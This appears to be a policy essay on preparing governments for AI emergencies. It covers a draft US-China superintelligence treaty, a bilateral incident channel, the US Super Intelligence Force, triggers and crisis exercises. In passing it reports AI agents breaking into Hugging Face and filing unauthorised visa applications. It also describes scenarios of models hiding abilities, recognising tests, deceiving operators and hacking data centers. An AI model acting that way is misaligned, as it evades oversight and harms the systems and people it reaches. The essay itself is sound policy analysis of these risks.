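If Washington used a domestic law to stop American labs, Chinese labs could keep working. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a US-only pause. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. These are rough guesses from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose staff think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably wipe out humanity. Six months could still be valuable if developers used it for safety work, but a president would find the pause very hard to defend once a rival had caught up. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that avoiding the worst risks will probably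 require cooperation among all governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies.

To halt AI development together, the United States and China would have to agree within months on what stops (large training runs, research done by existing models, or both), which chips count, who may enter whose data centers, and what happens if one side cheats. They would also need a way to bring in other countries and to decide when the halt ends. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union took about six years, including a long break, to negotiate their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

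### Agreements kept ready

Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that governments should write "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis. States would agree on the scope, main obligations and wording early, and settle the hardest questions, such as enforcement and cost sharing, when they approve the agreement. The agreements should be modular, so that officials can pick the parts that fit the crisis, and existing institutions should enforce them where possible. Some preparation doesn't need a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

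According to Chatham House, government offices already hold draft treaties on arms control, finance, trade and other fields. Its main example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that strongly warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A US-led draft of the amendment existed years before governments were ready to agree to it.

The history supports this, though it is less encouraging than it sounds. The US, Canada and Mexico put forward their proposal in 2009, a few months after Micronesia and Mauritius made a similar one, and governments adopted the amendment in October 2016. The amendment kept the basic design, in which every country would cut its use in steps, rich countries first, under the protocol's existing institutions, but it changed the timetable. The North American draft had a single schedule for developing countries.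 In Kigali, negotiators split them into two groups and let India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states freeze their use in 2028, four years after China and most other developing countries. The amendment took effect in 2019. Having a draft saved writing time, but the bargaining still took years, and there was no emergency to hurry it.

The Chernobyl disaster is a better test. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines the year before on which nuclear accidents states should report and what they should tell each other. Experts turned these guidelines into a convention over the summer, governments adopted it on September 26, and it took effect a month later. The five months from explosion to adoption would just about fit the window. But the convention only requires states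 to warn each other about accidents, which is much easier to accept than a limit on what they may build.

### A draft ban on superintelligence

The MIRI team has written the most detailed public draft of such a limit. It published the full text in November 2025 and describes the numbers as best guesses. An executive council, at first just the US and China, would run the agreement by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body beneath it. In urgent cases, the head of that body could act alone to change the limits for 30 days.

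The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that in advance, so the real limits are amounts of computation:

- Training a model with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal, as would further training of an existing model with more than 10^23.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
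- Anything smaller would be free of controls.

The top limit on training compute is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times that limit. Companies could keep running their existing models.

To enforce this, governments would have to control chips. Within 120 days, each country would find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site open to monitoring. The owners would keep their chips. AI chip factories would have to let monitors track every chip they make or stop production. The threshold is 16 because a cluster of that size needs about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24.

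Chip controls would weaken over time, because each year developers need roughly a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same ability. The draft therefore also bans some research on AI methods and on better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and be stationed inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea but defend it here as unavoidable.

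Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules, and could escalate to disrupting its project by other means. Gathering chips in known places also makes them easier to disable. The halt has no fixed end and might last decades. The conditions for lifting it might include years of demonstrated success at making AI systems do what people intend, and a single, globally monitored project to build the next systems.

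A country might leave the treaty much sooner. The draft discourages this by letting the council cap chip production and by requiring both founders to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, but existing chips would keep working. On the same assumptions as MIRI's arithmetic, a data center with 100,000 H100s could do 10^24 operations in under three hours and 10^26, Biden's threshold, in 12 days. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which is useful because building a bomb usually takes longer. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips and their supply chain, which might force a defector to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but judged that monitoring would be enough and would preserve the benefits of today's AI.

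### What nobody can improvise

Inspectors can start work fairly quickly once a treaty exists. The US created an agency for the missile treaty in January 1988, a month after signing, and inspections began that July. But those inspectors were counting missiles, and the two governments had already agreed exactly what they could look at. An AI inspector would have to work out what thousands of identical chips were calculating without seeing military secrets or customers' data. The times below are MIRI's, except the one for inspectors, which is a guess based on the 1988 timeline.

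| Part of the draft | What it needs | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest data centers | Satellite images, power records, company reports | Days or weeks |
| Moving smaller clusters into declared sites | Spare space and electricity | 120 days, possibly longer |
| Checking what chips are doing | Trained inspectors from both countries, tamper-proof cameras, agreed tests | Half a year or more |
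| Monitoring chips remotely | Secure mechanisms built into the chips | Two to five years, with weaker versions in months |

The MIRI team's draft concentrated on stopping training because, in August 2025, the team thought that existing models were not obviously able to advance AI research much just by running. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is no longer safe to assume. If current models already speed up research, inspectors would have to distinguish chips used to serve customers from chips used to design the next model. Scher and colleagues say that this is much harder than detecting training and might become impossible. With 2025 methods, chips connected by slow cables could run a model but not train one, and that model could still do research.

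If inspectors cannot verify what chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. This fallback needs little new technology. Power use and heat are fairly easy to measure from outside, so two governments with only months to act could probably confirm that each other's biggest data centers were off. The shutdown would also cut off the AI services that hospitals, banks and armies had come to depend on.

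### The channel announced in September 2026

The two governments have so far agreed on something far more modest. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on September 25, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). It also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Washington put more weight on incidents than Beijing did. Xi stressed keeping AI under human control, and Beijing presented the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported.

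InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, noted that the White House gave no start date for the US-China channel for AI incidents and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a Washington consultancy, explains that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggests an AI agent's unauthorized access to computers in either country as a likely trigger. China already has a reporting rule for major cyber incidents. In the US, reporting was still voluntary when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so even a well-designed channel would have been of no use until OpenAI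 worked out what had happened.

In a November speech before Trump's next meeting with Xi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither side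 included that in a written statement, and Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" on the same trip. By late November there was no public sign that the incident channel was working or that the dialogue had held a session of its own. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### What the Moscow-Washington hotline could do

The obvious model for a crisis channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which Chatham House also cites. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a key message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on August 30. It used teletype machines, which printed text, because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give leaders time to think.

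The hotline between Washington and Moscow was most useful for explaining movements that might look like an attack. When Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, during the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why US aircraft were flying toward the ship. If an escaped AI agent shut down a Chinese power grid, a similar hotline for AI incidents could let Washington quickly tell Beijing that no one had ordered it.

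Governments can lie over a hotline or refuse to answer it. When President Carter used the Moscow-Washington hotline in 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Moscow and Washington opened their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel still has no such rule, though officials could write one in a few pages.

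### Cheating, lost advantage and false warnings

The usual objection to any deal on AI is that parties could cheat. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centers of around 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be hard to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the draft treaty's legal limit in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations. The low limit therefore leaves a wide margin for undetected cheating, although the margin shrinks each year if the ban on research fails. The team also relies on whistleblowers, since few people have the skills for a secret project.

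American officials are more worried about giving up their lead. Bessent said in November that keeping it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. MIRI's team admits that its agreement would cede the lead but replies that even a 10% chance of extinction would make the trade worthwhile. A leader who puts the chance at 0.1% may not agree. Beijing could object that American companies would keep the stronger models they had already trained while Chinese labs would have to stop trying to catch up. Each government might accept a freeze more readily after a frightening incident in its own country.

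Neither Washington nor Beijing would automatically believe the other's warnings. Chinese officials might suspect that "our model escaped" was cover for a deliberate attack, and Americans might suspect that a warning about one of their labs was a trick to slow it down. But many warnings can include evidence that the other side can check. If Washington sends the addresses of the machines an agent is using and samples of its code, Chinese engineers can check their own networks within hours. They would need to send inspectors to check a claim that an unreleased model in California was about to become dangerous, or that its developer had stopped work on it.

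## The US Super Intelligence Force, triggers and rehearsals

Since October 2026, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has been mainly responsible for receiving any warning about a dangerous AI system, whether from Beijing or a lab in California, and telling the president what he could do. Clayton chairs a task force that President Trump named the Super Intelligence Force. It has a charter and a deadline, but it cannot order a company to do anything. As of early December, its leaders had not published any plan for a crisis.

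### The accord and the task force

The task force followed a set of promises by the companies. On September 29, Trump and six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of controls:

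1. The company monitors its models during training and after release for dangerous abilities, and keeps them from breaking into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The government appoints no common auditor, and the companies have not agreed on a single testing method. In this description, auditors also report only to the board, so if one discovered that an unreleased model was hiding its abilities, the directors could decide whether to tell the government.

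On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days, by November 28. The new name makes triggers harder to write because it also covers ordinary AI such as spam filters. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses "superintelligence" only for a future system so powerful that the government might consider nationalizing its developer.

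Trump announced the task force on October 4. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who threatened uncooperative labs with export controls; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who directs the Office of Personnel Management. The Hindustan Times also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, with David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

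Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA) in February, and Sacks publicly defended the June export order, so the group knows from experience what the existing powers can do. But a company might reasonably worry that the same people will use what it tells the group against it.

According to press reports on the charter, the task force will examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, water and emergency services. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes the part most relevant to an emergency, which makes Clayton responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". The task force must also advise Trump on civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation.

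### The first two months

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. This gave it 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so they should reach him by February 12, 2027. At the meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

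The Force's most useful project for a crisis is probably the reporting system that Michael is building, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and ways around models' safeguards. The charter also raises the possibility of a legal duty to report and of automated alerts, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a separate group on the accord.

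The task force's first case shows why officials want a legal duty to report incidents. Between May and August, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said officials told the company to help the affected organizations and prevent a repeat, and he cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said. The harm was trivial, but the incident involved a government website, and the public heard about it only in the fall.

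Kupor seems to expect the task force to rely largely on existing law. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* reports that it will focus more on holding developers to current criminal and civil law than on assessing what frontier models can do. Kupor told CNBC that officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves, and he suggested that outside auditors could report to boards while the government kept the ability to verify the results, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He also opposed a broad slowdown, arguing that no "magical kill switch" would stop other countries.

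Legal experts quoted there doubt that laws on hacking and defective products fit AI models. The main federal hacking statute, for instance, punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and a developer whose agent did so against the developer's wishes could argue that it lacked intent. Prosecution also comes after the harm, so it would not help officials decide what to do about a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

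The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it set up in a memorandum of October 13 and announced on November 5. Two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A law firm analysis in the National Law Review lists its six functions, including coordinating investigations, setting enforcement priorities, writing guidance on prosecutions and acting as the department's contact with Clayton. The task force also absorbs the unit the department created in January to challenge state AI laws in court.

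The Justice task force has asked prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. According to the analysis, this tends to slow cases down and gives company lawyers another office to lobby. In an emergency, though, an office that knew about every open AI case could be valuable, because it would notice if prosecutors in three cities were each investigating break-ins by the same model.

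Neither task force can test a model itself. That is the job of the Commerce Department's small testing center, which examined Fable's safeguards in June and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on November 8 that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

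Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will shape or suppress the findings. Supporters think closeness to the president could bring the center money and attention. In a crisis, it would also let the president act on test results sooner. But if the president ordered a company to stop, the company's lawyers would ask who had edited the test result, and the findings would be much more credible if the center had a reputation for independence.

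### No statute, and a new Congress

Representative Lori Trahan criticized the task force for lacking a durable strategy that Congress had authorized. Her fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey wondered whether it was a public relations exercise. Several influential Republican senators had not heard of the plans before Trump announced them.

Trahan's objection matters in two ways. The task force has to borrow every power it uses, such as the Commerce Department's export letters or the Pentagon's authority under the DPA, along with its legal weaknesses. Trump or his successor could also dissolve the task force with a signature. In 2018 the White House folded the National Security Council's pandemic unit into other offices, less than two years before Covid. Even a statute doesn't fully prevent this. In 2022 Congress created a White House pandemic office, which Wasil and colleagues cite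 as an example for AI, but by mid-2025 news reports described it as almost empty.

The November 3 midterm elections changed who will judge the task force's recommendations. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. The new Congress meets on January 3, about 40 days before the task force's deadline.

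Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the draft she presented with Republican Jay Obernolte in June, and may go ahead without him. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build its next AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act mostly doesn't cover this internal work. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to go further and let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

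Trump could veto any of this. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring see bipartisan interest in several areas but call the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Democrats will not need Trump's signature to investigate, and the new chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, are keeping a list of the inquiries that members have promised. WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms And AI*, expects questions about the testing center's independence and about budget and staff cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Hearings could reveal gaps in the government's preparations before an emergency does, but they could also take up much of the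 time of the few officials working on those preparations.

Congress has not decided which of its members would deal with an AI emergency. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction. A new House caucus, led by George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, plans to respond quickly to an emergency by using members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what went wrong. Caucuses are informal groups with no subpoena power, so this one would depend on people being willing to talk.

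### The parts of a procedure

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined how the federal government would handle three emergencies: an AI system escaping control, a foreign theft of model weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. They recommended inspectors, a hotline, regular drills, and written plans for each scenario, with "red lines" or "triggers" that would activate them. They also called for a clear division of work between departments and a dedicated emergency unit that would forecast dangerous abilities and alert the president's security advisers. They noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI.

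In 2025 RAND, a policy research organization in California, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The study covers the first scenario and divides the response into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Its most important finding for a crisis is that governments and companies share no definition of losing control of a system, so two labs could see the same behavior and only one might raise an alarm. It recommends that governments and companies agree on warning signs and rules for disclosing incidents, protect employees who speak up, and practice containment together.

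The two studies suggest six parts that a procedure needs. The United States has pieces of most of them.

| Part | What it needs | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Testers who can examine unreleased models | A weakened testing center, with access that depends on the companies |
| Reporting | A list of what counts, a deadline and someone to call | Voluntary; Michael's system in preparation |
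| Trigger | A written condition and a person who decides whether it is met | None made public |
| Decision-makers | Named officials and deputies for each kind of order | The task force advises; departments hold the powers |
| Options | Draft orders that lawyers have already checked | Required by the charter, none made public |
| Authority to stop | A law that covers training and internal use | None that clearly does |

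The government has made some progress since 2024. CISA ran two exercises that year with companies and other agencies, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a center where companies and agencies would exchange warnings about AI threats. WilmerHale's lawyers still expected Congress to ask about the center's status in November 2026.

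As a hypothetical example, the trigger could be a lab's own measurement that AI has tripled the speed of its research for a month.

1. The lab has 24 hours to tell a duty officer at a named office. An employee who thinks the lab is hiding the result can call the same number.
2. Within three days, government testers get access to the model and to the lab's measurements.
3. On the fifth day, the testers tell a panel of three named officials whether the condition is met and how sure they are.
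4. The panel chooses from orders drafted in advance. The mildest places inspectors in the lab, a stronger one reserves computing power for safety tests under the DPA, and the strongest asks Congress to pass a prepared law halting the training.
5. Leaders of both parties in Congress see the evidence the same day, and any order lapses after 30 days unless Congress renews it.

Most of this is administrative work that officials could finish in a few months, but Congress would have to pass the law in the fourth step.

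Whether a lab reports an incident also depends on how it expects officials to react. Aviation regulators dealt with this in 1976 by having NASA, which does not regulate pilots, collect their confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Under the task force's plan, labs would report to a system built by Michael, knowing that he had threatened export controls. Fear may lead labs to quickly report incidents that outsiders would discover anyway, but a lab that alone knew about a near miss would have more reason to keep quiet.

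### Exercises

Rehearsals are the cheapest way to test such a procedure. RAND has run an exercise called "The Day After" since the early 1990s, first on nuclear crises. Players face a crisis set some years in the future and draft advice for the president under time pressure. They then return to the present and say what they wish the government had done beforehand. In 1995 RAND used the method for cyberattacks, with senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry playing through a Persian Gulf crisis set in 2000. One lesson was that a government might not know who was attacking it, or which of its own agencies was in charge.

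RAND has since used the same method for advanced AI. In its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, published in 2025, players act as the president's most senior security advisers while cyberattacks by an unknown attacker cause deaths and damage in the United States. The attacker could be a foreign government, criminals or an AI system that nobody controls. RAND found that the players' strategy depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. Players who blamed another state considered deterring or punishing it, while those who blamed an uncontrolled AI had a reason to cooperate with that state. RAND recommended faster ways to analyze AI-driven attacks, sturdier infrastructure, and plans and communication channels agreed beforehand.

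The Hugging Face break-in followed this pattern on a much smaller scale, since for several days nobody knew whose agents were responsible. If officials had wrongly blamed China during that time, the consequences could have been serious.

CISA's exercises were closer to everyday emergencies. About 150 specialists from government and industry took part in the two sessions, which covered attacks on AI systems, the second in the financial sector. Neither was about a company losing control of its own model. Unlike most games, the exercises produced a document that officials can use.

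In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game that began among researchers in Cambridge, England, players run governments and companies in the longer race to powerful AI. In 2024 its organizers reviewed 43 games played over four years. Races between teams repeatedly made the situation less stable, and teams found it hard to reconcile the interests of companies and states. These results are suggestive at best, because the organizers write the rules that decide how fast AI advances and what happens to players who ignore safety. The games are better at showing which decisions players find hard than at predicting what will happen.

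### Crimson Contagion

Even a good exercise can change very little. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulated influenza pandemic that began in China and reached the United States with returning travelers. It involved 19 federal agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals, dozens of local health departments and tribes, and more than 100 private organizations. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died.

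A draft report in October 2019, about two months before the first reports of a new disease in Wuhan, described problems that would recur in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants did not know which federal agency was in charge. The health department lacked clear authority and money to lead the response, the country could not make enough masks and other supplies, and officials were confused about how to use the DPA.

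Much of this then happened. In late January 2020 the health secretary, Alex Azar, led the White House task force on the virus. Vice President Mike Pence replaced him on February 26, and about three weeks later the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over the daily response. The national stockpile held roughly 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Federal agencies mostly waited until mid-March to order masks in bulk, and Trump first used the DPA to compel a company, General Motors, on March 27.

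The exercise's organizers had only a few months to act on what they learned, too little time to build factories. But deciding who would be in charge and drafting a DPA order for masks cost almost nothing. The report listed the problems without giving a particular official the money and a deadline to fix them. Clayton's report could have the same flaw. If it recommends that someone clarify which department would order a lab to stop, it will repeat a finding the government made about pandemics in 2019.

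### Building capacity before choosing rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose a way for governments to prepare for transformative AI without first settling how dangerous it is. They think it may well arrive within about ten years, its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and nobody yet knows the best way to govern it. Governments would eventually need some rules because the technology has military uses, and capable institutions take years to build. Governments therefore risk writing bad rules if they regulate now, and risk having nobody able to write or enforce good ones if they wait for certainty.

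Winter and Bullock propose building the ability to regulate while postponing most of the regulation. Governments would require reports from frontier developers, protect whistleblowers, test models before release, and set up secure channels for sharing information with allies. They would publish voluntary standards for guarding model weights. They would also put technical definitions in rules that agencies can update quickly instead of in statutes. Winter and Bullock argue that the burden on companies would be negligible and that the main cost would fall on taxpayers.

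These proposals are hard to fault on cost. Increasing CAISI's budget tenfold would bring it to $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend. Both optimists and pessimists about AI could vote for the increase.

The plan is less neutral than it sounds, because a government that has inspectors and information can use them for unintended purposes. People who distrust the administration may not want it to have better tools. Independent auditors, reports to Congress and a ban on using safety information in contract disputes would reduce the danger, but legislators would have to adopt them at the start.

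Broad, flexible authority helps an agency facing the unknown, but it also creates a legal difficulty because judges distrust such authority when they apply the major questions doctrine. Congress could let an agency update a computing threshold every year without much legal risk, but a clause letting the agency respond to transformative AI as it saw fit would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

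### When the evidence is disputed

Winter and Bullock would have governments regulate once it becomes clear that they must, but this may never become clear in time. Wasil and colleagues admit that scientists may not agree on the assumptions behind their scenarios until an emergency is dangerously close. In their loss-of-control scenario, the AI system can tell when someone is testing it. It occasionally tries to deceive its operators or hack its data center, but the attempts seem pointless, and it otherwise behaves like a helpful assistant. The evaluators do not think they could tell if it was lying. An official deciding at that moment would have a company insisting that the model was safe, a few frightened employees, and test results that supported both sides.

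Officials have hesitated even with better evidence than that. On January 22 and 23, 2020, the World Health Organization's emergency committee split over whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency. The organization declared one a week later, on January 30, by which time confirmed cases had risen from about 580 to about 7,800.

They also remember what happened to people who acted too early. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu that experts thought might resemble the strain of 1918. President Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people got the vaccine, several hundred developed a rare form of paralysis, and no epidemic came. The government stopped the program in December, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control, who had pressed for it, soon lost his job.

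Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the next health secretary, concluded that officials had decided more than they needed to, and too early. The government had to order the vaccine in March to have it by the fall, but it could have stored the doses and watched for a second outbreak before deciding whether to inject everyone.

The same separation would make an AI trigger easier to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a loss of control would cost $1 trillion and that a halt of either length would prevent it half the time. A two-week pause at one lab that costs $2 billion is worth ordering if the chance of disaster is above 0.4%. A year-long halt across the industry that costs $100 billion needs a chance above 20%. An official who puts the chance at 2% and one who puts it at 15% can therefore agree on the pause, though both would reject the long halt. Counting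 the benefit to foreign rivals would raise both thresholds, probably the one for the long halt more.

False alarms would be a problem even for mild steps. If testers check five labs every quarter and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding danger, they will produce about one false alarm a year. Requiring confirmation from a second, independent test with the same error rate would cut that to about one every 20 years. However, two tests of the same model often make the same mistakes, and a dangerous model that recognized the tests might pass both.

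A written procedure can also set out what happens when experts disagree. Normally officials do nothing when a trigger is disputed, which favors the company. Congress could reverse this default for minor steps that are easy to undo, so that inspectors arrive and the government reserves computing power unless testers can show that the model is below the threshold. More drastic steps, such as halting all large training runs, would still need proof and a vote. If the threshold were a doubling of research speed, inspectors would already have gone to Anthropic, because the range of METR's estimate for the company includes a doubling.
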